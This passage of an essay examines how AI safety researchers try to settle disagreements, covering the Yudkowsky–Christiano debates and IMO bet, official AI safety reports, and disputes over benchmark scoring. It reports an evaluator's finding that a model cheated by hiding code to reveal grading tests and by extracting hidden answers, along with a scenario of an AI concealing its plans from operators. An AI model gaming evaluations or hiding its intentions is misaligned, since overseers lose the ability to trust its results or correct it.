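The post appeared shortly after Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs. Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear war. One defender in the comments said he was describing deterrence, in which a country threatens force so that it won't have to use it. She blamed the misreading on limited working memory, saying that many people can't keep track of two claims and the relation between them. Another commenter replied that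 the defender was also adding context, since the passage didn't mention deterrence. A third argued that anyone who had spent five minutes looking for sentences that readers might misinterpret would have found this one.

The most useful advice comes from the third commenter, who suggests that a speaker say which actions she rejects before she compares two outcomes. This takes more words, but neither side has to adopt the other's norms. Bensinger's list contains a similar compromise. He wants people to be free to discuss one point without taking a position on everything around it, but he also says context is often important.

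### Jargon and conformity

Lewis complained that rationalists had too many terms that outsiders find hard to understand, for ideas that aren't especially difficult. He thought "look for key considerations" was a clearer way to say what was useful about double crux. A reader of the original essay pointed out that it didn't explain "TAPs" or the "Inner Simulator". He worried that such terms made LessWrong look like a clique, and that people who wanted to belong would feel they had to attend CFAR's events. Tyre, however, thought that spreading the word "crux" was the greatest benefit of teaching the class, because people who know it can quickly ask each other what would change their minds.

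CFAR's teachers have sometimes had different aims. Leah, who taught there for a year, used to describe her job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain", and said that some of her colleagues had taken the job to reduce existential risk but she hadn't. People who learn a method in such a setting may also pick up their teachers' concerns. If many of them come to worry about AI, an outsider can't tell whether that's because of the method or the people around them.

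Cowen made a broader criticism in a 2017 interview, calling the rationality community another kind of religion, with a culturally specific way of seeing the world. He objected to the idea that its members had found the one objective point of view. In 2023, a commenter on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* quoted him as saying that people worried about AI needed to handle many more kinds of argument. Cowen had asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among the signatories of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

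Another commenter found people from history and philosophy in the letter, along with self-described priests, teachers and librarians. A third said most people in the humanities wouldn't join until they believed there was a problem, and those he knew thought the technologists had scared themselves by believing their own hype. He suggested presenting dangerous AI as another case of companies keeping the profits and leaving the public with the costs, as polluters do. That might well bring in people who care about corporate power, but it would also tie a claim about what AI might do to a view about who is to blame. LessWrong's norms encourage people to judge the two separately.

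## What happened when rationalists argued about alignment by these standards?

By 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano had been arguing about AI for years. They used the same vocabulary, followed the same research, and thought people should state probabilities and make predictions. If sharing methods and most of the facts were enough to settle a dispute about alignment, theirs should have been one of the easiest.

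### The 2021 conversations

In the autumn of 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosted a series of live chat-room conversations, mostly between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. The institute published the transcripts. Other people commented on the exchanges in shared documents, where Yudkowsky answered them point by point.

In September Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, about how hard alignment is. He argued that any AI capable of something very large, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI, would have to be so good at finding ways to reach goals that it would be dangerous by default. Ngo thought AI systems might do a lot of useful research before they became that dangerous. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest impact to transforming the world. Christiano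 expected rapid economic growth to come first, while Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would double in four years before the world ended.

The format was good at clearing up misunderstandings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, described Yudkowsky as believing in a pit that an AI falls into once it gets close enough to general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this combined two claims. He was nearly sure that a capable enough system would go on to become superintelligent, but he thought it only possible that systems would improve very fast before that point just because developers gave them more computing power. Tallinn accepted the distinction, and they agreed on separate words for the two stages.

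Yudkowsky also described an AI that plots openly against its operators, realises that they object, and starts hiding its plans. The operators see the plotting stop and conclude their latest fix has worked. Like David and Emma, he thought good behaviour could be poor evidence of good intentions. Tallinn wanted him to debate this scenario with Ngo, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Ngo would first need to disagree with it.

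Ngo said afterwards that he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than explanations of the past, and that Yudkowsky had seemed confused about why this mattered to him. Ngo took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed, and he changed his mind about how far to trust Yudkowsky.

### A prediction they disagreed on

Yudkowsky and Christiano seemed to expect very different futures, but they found it surprisingly difficult to name an event that one of them thought much more likely than the other did. Yudkowsky suggested several developments that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the second only after people had confronted the risk from misaligned AI. He offered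 to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a forecast they disagreed on, in competition mathematics. Christiano recorded the disagreement in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold medal and gave no figure for the hardest problem.

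Christiano also calculated how much the result should change people's trust in each man. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if one did, someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If none did, the same person would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano soon withdrew this as advice to onlookers because neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. One commenter suggested that a gold medal should shift people's trust by a factor of about 1.05.

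Christiano expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem. He said the test had little to do with deep questions about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems. Other questions would have been more revealing, but they couldn't find one they disagreed about.

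Even with a question this specific, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market based on the bet, disputed whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano eventually said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

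In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, because students who couldn't reliably win bronze might win gold if they had more time, worked together or submitted only their best attempts. He also declined to comment on results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance.

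The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. But neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under his definition, so by the terms he had set in 2022, he should have moved less towards Yudkowsky's view than after a complete success. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that an AI system had solved.

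Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one, though he too had thought gold unlikely. It would take about seven independent successes of this size to favour him by more than 100 to one, but the two men had found only one question to test. By the time they had the answer, many people already considered transformative AI far more likely than Christiano had in 2022. A commenter on the original post admitted losing track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement. The exchange left a public record of who was more accurate, which most arguments don't, but it is very weak evidence of who is right about alignment.

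### A list of reasons for disaster, and a reply

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He had failed several times to write an organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, he said, so he was posting a disorganised one. He set a low bar for success. He would accept any method that gave a powerful AI less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The core of his argument runs roughly as follows:

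1. An AI much smarter than people could kill everyone if it had a reason to.
2. Developers can't avoid the problem by holding back, because about two years after one of them can build such a system, five others will be able to.
3. Someone therefore has to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act" that stops the rest. His illustration was destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't actually advocate this. A weak and safe system couldn't do anything so drastic.
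4. Developers can only train and test an AI safely while it is weak, so its alignment has to survive a large increase in its abilities. Some problems, such as deliberate deception, may not appear until then.
5. If its alignment fails at that point, everyone dies and nobody can try again.

He thought alignment was possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

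Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. The table sorts some of them by premise type, with a row added for epistemic standards.

| Type | Christiano agrees that | Christiano disagrees about |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | few researchers focus effectively on the technical problems most relevant to existential risk | whether Yudkowsky has addressed the most serious proposals for alignment |
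| Forecast | AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or even months | whether AI will greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous |
| Causal belief | training an AI to earn a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward | how much people can learn from failures in weaker systems |
| Definition | (none listed) | whether "pivotal act" is a useful concept |
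| Evaluation | it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance | how toxic it is for a developer to seek overwhelming power in order to restrict dangerous AI |
| Epistemic standard | researchers shouldn't assume that alignment is easy just because that would give them hope | how much confidence Yudkowsky's arguments can support |

By a rough count, 16 of the 27 disagreements are mainly about forecasts or causal beliefs, slightly below the two-thirds that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests. Many of Christiano's points mix several types, though, and someone else might sort them differently. Hardly any of the disagreements are about the current state of AI. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky "draws controversial conclusions from uncontroversial evidence", a complaint one would expect between people who accept the same basic facts but still disagree.

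Yudkowsky and Christiano both know that evolution produced humans, who often pursue goals other than having as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky treats this as a warning about training AI. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He argues that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least within the current range of human behaviour. Learning more facts about evolution wouldn't settle which comparison they should use.

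Their other main disagreement is about standards. In five of the 27 points, Christiano calls Yudkowsky overconfident. He compares the two of them to mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Each hunch may come from long experience, but the mathematicians should settle the matter by writing a proof that others can check. Christiano argues that if Yudkowsky's intuitions instead come from watching the world for 20 years, they should help him predict better than his critics, and he offered to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

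A commenter objected that experts can be right about things they can't yet explain, so their confidence should depend on how often they are right, not on how easily they persuade others. People who replied accepted this but thought good intuitions should still lead to successful predictions about something. That raises the two men's earlier problem of finding predictions they disagreed on.

Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for the people he disagreed with. If Christiano was right, years of discussion had left an important gap in understanding. But Christiano did give up one of his own claims, that AI would make human alignment research obsolete well before it understood much of the world better than people do. When a commenter questioned the claim, he agreed that it was wrong and crossed it out.

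Another reader had privately written a list of objections to *AGI Ruin* and found 11 of them in Christiano's reply. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private, and whether people feared a hostile reaction until someone like Christiano spoke first. Several told him that his condescension was partly to blame. Shared rules in favour of candid criticism evidently hadn't been enough to make people offer it, so the published debate may understate how many people disagreed with him.

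### Maps of the disagreements

Researchers have also tried to chart these disputes. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of key hypotheses in AI alignment, hoping it would help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. Arrows connect disputed claims, such as whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals, to the problems and research plans that depend on them.

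*List of disagreements in AI safety*, a later wiki page, lists the questions that matter most for decisions, such as when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, and under each, the narrower questions that would help answer it. One entry is about whether rival AI companies will share or trade much of what they build. Yudkowsky expects less of this than the economist Robin Hanson does. But Hanson would also expect little sharing if AGI requires only a few big insights, so the two agree on an if-then statement of the kind double crux aims for.

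The page also explains why such a map may not settle much. Participants keep returning to a few examples, such as the difference between humans and chimpanzees or the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because the systems they are arguing about don't exist yet. Many of the disagreements seem to come down to intuition, which an outsider can't easily examine. The page cites David Manheim's more hopeful suggestion that some or most of them may just be confusion over definitions.

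Interviews can also map disagreements. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked every participant the same questions about when human-level AI would arrive and whether it could cause an existential catastrophe. The interviewer also asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. Since everyone assumed the same outcome, their answers show what they think would prevent a catastrophe.

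### Is it worth trying to settle old disagreements?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute eventually concluded that it usually isn't. In a 2023 essay, he estimated that he had spent about 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano, and about 105 more with four people at Open Philanthropy. These were very rough guesses, and the Christiano figure could have been anywhere from 50 to 200. He had tried open argument, moderated discussion, slow correspondence and live written debate, but none seemed to speed things up much.

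In 2014 Soares hoped that people could agree if they stayed in a room together for long enough. He now thinks even several weeks wouldn't be enough. He argues that established researchers already agree about most things they can easily test, and that their remaining disagreements come from differences throughout their worldviews. He still recommends publishing arguments, because writing them down improves them and may persuade bystanders. He also sees some value in talking to opponents to find weak points in one's own case, but he wouldn't do it to convert a particular person who has disagreed for years.

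His evidence comes from his own conversations, and he admits he isn't a master at explaining his views. Readers suggested several things he might have missed:

- One asked how many of the hours with Christiano had followed CFAR's double crux procedure.
- Another was surprised that people had spent so little time on disagreements this important.
- A third proposed that opponents publish a list of experiments that would change their minds, let other people run them, and stop arguing until the results came in.
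- A fourth reported some success with having one person learn both views thoroughly and then work out how the concepts in one correspond to those in the other.

A colleague defended Soares on the second point. A thousand hours spent on one person would be a large part of a working year, and that time could go into research or explaining the problem to people who find it easier to follow.

In the most worrying reply, a commenter argued that an ordinary machine learning engineer has little reason to study the arguments of a field that has disagreed about basic matters for years and has produced few predictions that distinguish its theories. So unresolved disputes may harm the field even if the participants can live with them. Soares's reasoning accounts for the hours the two sides would save, but not for the credibility the field might gain.

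These exchanges mostly failed to produce agreement, as did the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whose participants had less in common. Bystanders seem to have gained more than the participants. One reader had spoken to several people who found the 2021 conversations useful when entering the field, because the transcripts helped them understand the possible dangers and why experts disagreed about them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits Mill's view that debate does the most good to listeners.

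### Which side are you on?

By 2025, people in AI safety were increasingly arguing about what to do. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, divided the community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically say someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so their company or country should do it first. Camp B says nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

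People in the two camps can agree on a lot. Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI is a very difficult policy problem. Even among people with the same beliefs about today's models, someone who thinks this is nearly impossible has a reason to join Camp A, while someone who thinks building powerful AI means nearly certain death has a reason to join Camp B.

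Many replies to Tegmark's post were about whether he should have asked the question this way. One commenter said it was fine to point out a major disagreement, but that asking people to pick a side encouraged them to make a belief part of their identity. He thought this used up some of the community's shared capacity for clear thinking, and that anyone doing it should say so and explain why it was justified. Another commenter answered that the norms that make LessWrong a wonderful place to seek the truth aren't always the ones most likely to keep people alive. This commenter thought people sometimes have to fight for what they want, and even shame their opponents.

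Here, people who had spent years trying to share epistemic standards disagreed about them. The second commenter liked LessWrong's norms but thought an emergency could justify setting them aside. This is a problem for any community that relies on shared standards instead of shared conclusions, because its members may be most tempted to abandon those standards when they are most worried.

The division also led one person to stop really identifying as an effective altruist. This person, who had reposted Tegmark's piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A. Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, had been one of the main sources of support for AI safety. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the present field partly to LessWrong and partly to Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient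 Giving, and finds "vast disagreement" within it. These people agreed that AI could be catastrophic, but they had no common plan.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response to Tegmark, called his division counterproductive and offered a different one. Some people didn't fit either of Tegmark's camps. One commenter had wanted to build powerful AI before someone evil did, but gave up on that after realising how hard alignment was. This person now supported Camp B where it had a chance, but expected it to fail, so also worked on ways to make Camp A's systems safer.

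When someone asked what would have changed the commenter's mind sooner, the commenter replied that the people giving the warnings had lost credibility by failing to see how quickly neural networks would lead to AGI. In the commenter's view, they should have started from how those networks work, and then asked exactly how the commenter planned to align one.

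## Can official reports and shared measurements supply the baseline?

Tegmark's two camps argued on a forum where nobody had the job of establishing which facts they shared. Governments gave scientists that job at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when they asked for an international assessment of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Bengio and colleagues have since published two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, the second in February 2026.

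### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, then senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees review a combined draft. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, so no government or company can veto a finding. The writers don't recommend policies.

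The writing group includes people with very different expectations. Kapoor thinks AI will change society gradually, while Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has argued that AI could greatly speed up its own development. The UN, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), the EU and 29 countries, including China, each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The United States did not, although the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta commented on the draft.

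Bengio and colleagues describe this process without mentioning a vote or a way to attach a dissenting opinion. They report disagreements in the text, with phrases such as "most experts agree" and "experts disagree". A reader seldom learns how many experts hold each view, or who they are. One exception is a forecasting study about whether progress could speed up enough for advances like those of 2018 to 2024 to take only two years. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, while superforecasters gave it 8%.

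### What the 2026 edition treats as known

| Status | Examples from the February 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Established | AI systems converse fluently in many languages and solve exam-style science problems at graduate level. Criminals use AI for scams and cyberattacks. Models have become better at telling tests from real use. |
| Disputed | Will automation reduce employment overall? Will AI that helps with AI research greatly accelerate progress? Will businesses adopt AI quickly once it proves useful? |
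| Unknown | When will a particular capability appear? How well do test scores predict performance in real work? How common are AI-enabled scams and fraud? |

Most of the established items are current facts, which is what a factual baseline needs, but they go out of date quickly. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed several things that most experts agreed AI couldn't do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. By July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cited a solution by the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol to the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

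Forecasts in the same edition went out of date just as quickly. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would answer 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. The best score on the test's first three tiers had already reached 88% by spring 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If a sceptic and a worried researcher had both adopted the February list, they would have agreed that summer but been wrong about some of the facts.

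### A range from plateau to rapid acceleration

Bengio and colleagues consider anything "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration" plausible through 2030, and say there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The OECD developed four scenarios for them, each with a historical parallel.

| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
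| Stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Slows | Works as a useful assistant that can operate a computer, but can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month, given general directions | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
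| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD calls all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities for them. Someone who thinks a stall is 90% likely and someone who thinks it is 5% likely can both accept this. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it, and the *AI 2027* team probably could too, so it doesn't resolve their main disagreement. Koçak and colleagues' podcast guests also disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and causal beliefs differed, and a baseline this open settles few of those differences.

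It does settle some smaller matters. Anyone who claims that progress must soon stop, or that nothing can stop it, has to explain why a large group of experts is wrong to leave the question open. Both sides also have to account for the same trends. For example, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months.

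Even these trends need careful reading. Bengio and colleagues say in one place that training could use 125 times as much computing power by 2030, and in another that it could use roughly 3,000 times as much. The difference seems to come from the starting date, since fivefold growth a year gives the first figure after three years and the second after five.

The scenarios are most useful for finding out why people's expectations differ. Progress might stall if investors lose confidence or larger training runs bring smaller gains, and it might accelerate if AI takes over much of AI research. Someone who expects fast progress and someone who expects slow progress can ask each other about these causes, and may find they disagree about only one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need plans for several scenarios. That advice holds whichever scenario is right, but it doesn't settle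 whether lawmakers should act before the evidence is in.

### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from countries in every region, including the United States, and serve as individuals. They have a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. The United Nations released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

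Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, made a strong case for shared facts. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes her as saying, "Without facts you can't have truth. Without truth you can't have trust." But the panel's members could write a report together without endorsing every point. They declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with its findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

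The United Nations panel also points out that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A baseline that included only the American figure would be accurate but would mislead policymakers in Denmark.

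Scientists at a conference in Singapore tried instead to agree on which research would be worth doing. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus in 2025. According to Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers of the latest edition sent participants a draft and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, looking for points of broad agreement. This time the participants came from 13 countries. They added a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents over the past year had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

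Tegmark sat on the steering committee, and the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. He thinks nobody should race to build superintelligence, and some of those companies are trying to build it. Tegmark and the contributors could still agree that researchers need tests that work even when a model knows it is being tested, which Chloe, David and Emma also needed. Casper and Mindermann attribute this agreement to common interest. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts both.

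This is close to the limited consensus that *Disagreements about Alignment* recommended, in which people agree on what would help without agreeing on what will happen. The Singapore participants made agreement easier by leaving out policy. They had also all chosen to attend a conference on AI safety, so their agreement is weak evidence about the views of researchers who think the subject is a distraction.

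The three documents aren't independent. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee, and the Singapore organisers drew their draft partly from the international report. The same claim appearing in all three therefore doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

### One model, three time horizons

Casper and Mindermann warn that the results of AI tests can depend heavily on the set-up. So although people can check how evaluators obtained a measurement, it may not be a safer foundation than a report. Two results from 2026 illustrate the problem.

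METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this isn't how long a system can run. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. To estimate it, METR gives the system software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

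P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

Small differences in the results can change h a lot. If β is 0.6 and a model succeeds at 55% of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives it a horizon of about 11 hours. If it succeeds at 80% of them, the horizon is about 81 hours, and at 90% it is over 300. METR has few tasks long enough to check such figures directly, so it has to extrapolate from shorter ones.

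In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

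| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the first figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The last figure would mean it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

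People could agree on what the model did in every task and still choose different rows, because the choice depends partly on what counts as completing a task. A manager who wants working software would count cheating as failure, since she can't use a stolen answer. A security specialist might count it as a sign of skill, because he worries about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data from several of the long tasks that METR most needed, so that option is less neutral than it sounds.

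METR wrote of the three numbers, "We do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement." It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So the evaluators used their expectations about progress to interpret the measurement, and someone who expected a sudden jump might have interpreted it differently.

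METR also found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring. The cheating was obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might, like Emma, become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says they checked only for confidential information and that their review didn't change the post's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. People who distrust AI companies therefore have a reason to discount the result, even if they trust METR.

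### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores more for finishing in fewer moves. To test an AI model, evaluators connect it to the games with software called a harness, which shows the model the board, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

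The dispute behind these figures began when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers looked at its games and saw that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

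OpenAI recommends that people who compare models use these settings, which match the ones in its own products. The company gains from higher scores, but it reasonably argues that human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now publishes both kinds of score and says they measure different things. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize trusts this harness for comparing models and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The other harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored with the Standard harness at full effort.

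Many people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol. That is still a huge improvement, but the mixed comparison makes it look like thirteen times.

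Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar problem when they defined human ability to include tools and their critic didn't. Someone who asks what Astra itself can do will prefer 62.7%, and someone who asks what a customer can do with it will prefer 99.9%. Neither figure shows that AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming so, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

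### What climate scientists have learned about consensus

Climate scientists have been writing consensus reports for much longer. Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors assess the published research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily reject it later in a negotiation. The first report appeared in 1990 and informed the talks that led to the 1992 UN climate convention. By 2021, the authors could call it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

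The AI report doesn't need governments to approve its text, so it can be produced faster and more freely, but no government has committed itself to the findings. It also has less theory to build on. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, so the first IPCC report could start from a shared basic theory, whereas alignment researchers are still looking for one.

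Consensus can also make a subject look more certain than it is. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC for this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The IPCC's report that year projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, because scientists couldn't yet model it well enough to agree on a figure. The report mentioned the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have missed one of the most serious risks. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted future reports to explain the extreme possibilities and describe the range of their authors' views, including any disagreements.

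The IPCC has since moved in that direction. In 2021, it gave a likely range for sea level and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 was possible with very high emissions, though it had low confidence in that figure.

Bengio and colleagues avoid the mistake of 2007, since their range for 2030 includes both extremes. But they only partly follow the second piece of advice. They report that experts disagree about whether AI will accelerate its own development, but not which experts expect this or what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published that kind of detail about 22 forecasters, and it would help readers understand the dispute better than another statement that opinions differ.

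Even a clear consensus may not change what people want to do. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), an online experiment with more than 10,000 people. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis.

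People who read the first message had a more accurate idea of what scientists think than a control group did, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by only about a tenth, and their worry by even less. The message didn't directly increase their support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

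The messages worked better on people who had less trust in climate scientists and on people with right-leaning views, partly because they had underestimated the consensus. So hearing about agreement can correct a mistake without driving people further apart. But the participants weren't climate scientists arguing with one another, and most had probably never studied the evidence, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano already know what other researchers think.

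Running the experiment with AI would first require a comparable statement. Researchers would probably come close to 97% agreement that chatbots can converse fluently in many languages, but few people doubt it. Experts disagree about progress to 2030, and an accurate message would have to say so. One reader might take that disagreement as a reason to prepare for the worst, and another as a reason to ignore the subject.

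## Can people who disagree about the facts agree on what to do?

When Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told people how many climate scientists agree, support for public action didn't directly increase. So people can come to agree about the science without agreeing on a policy. People who expect very different futures also sometimes support the same measures. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team tested how far such agreement could go in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

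### An essay by two sets of opponents

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who signed the essay, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan hadn't changed his mind by 2026, when he said in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects would take decades, "not months or years".

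Much of the dispute is about what limits the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could only put them on more roads as they became safer. The *AI 2027* side replies in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and nothing stops that from improving.

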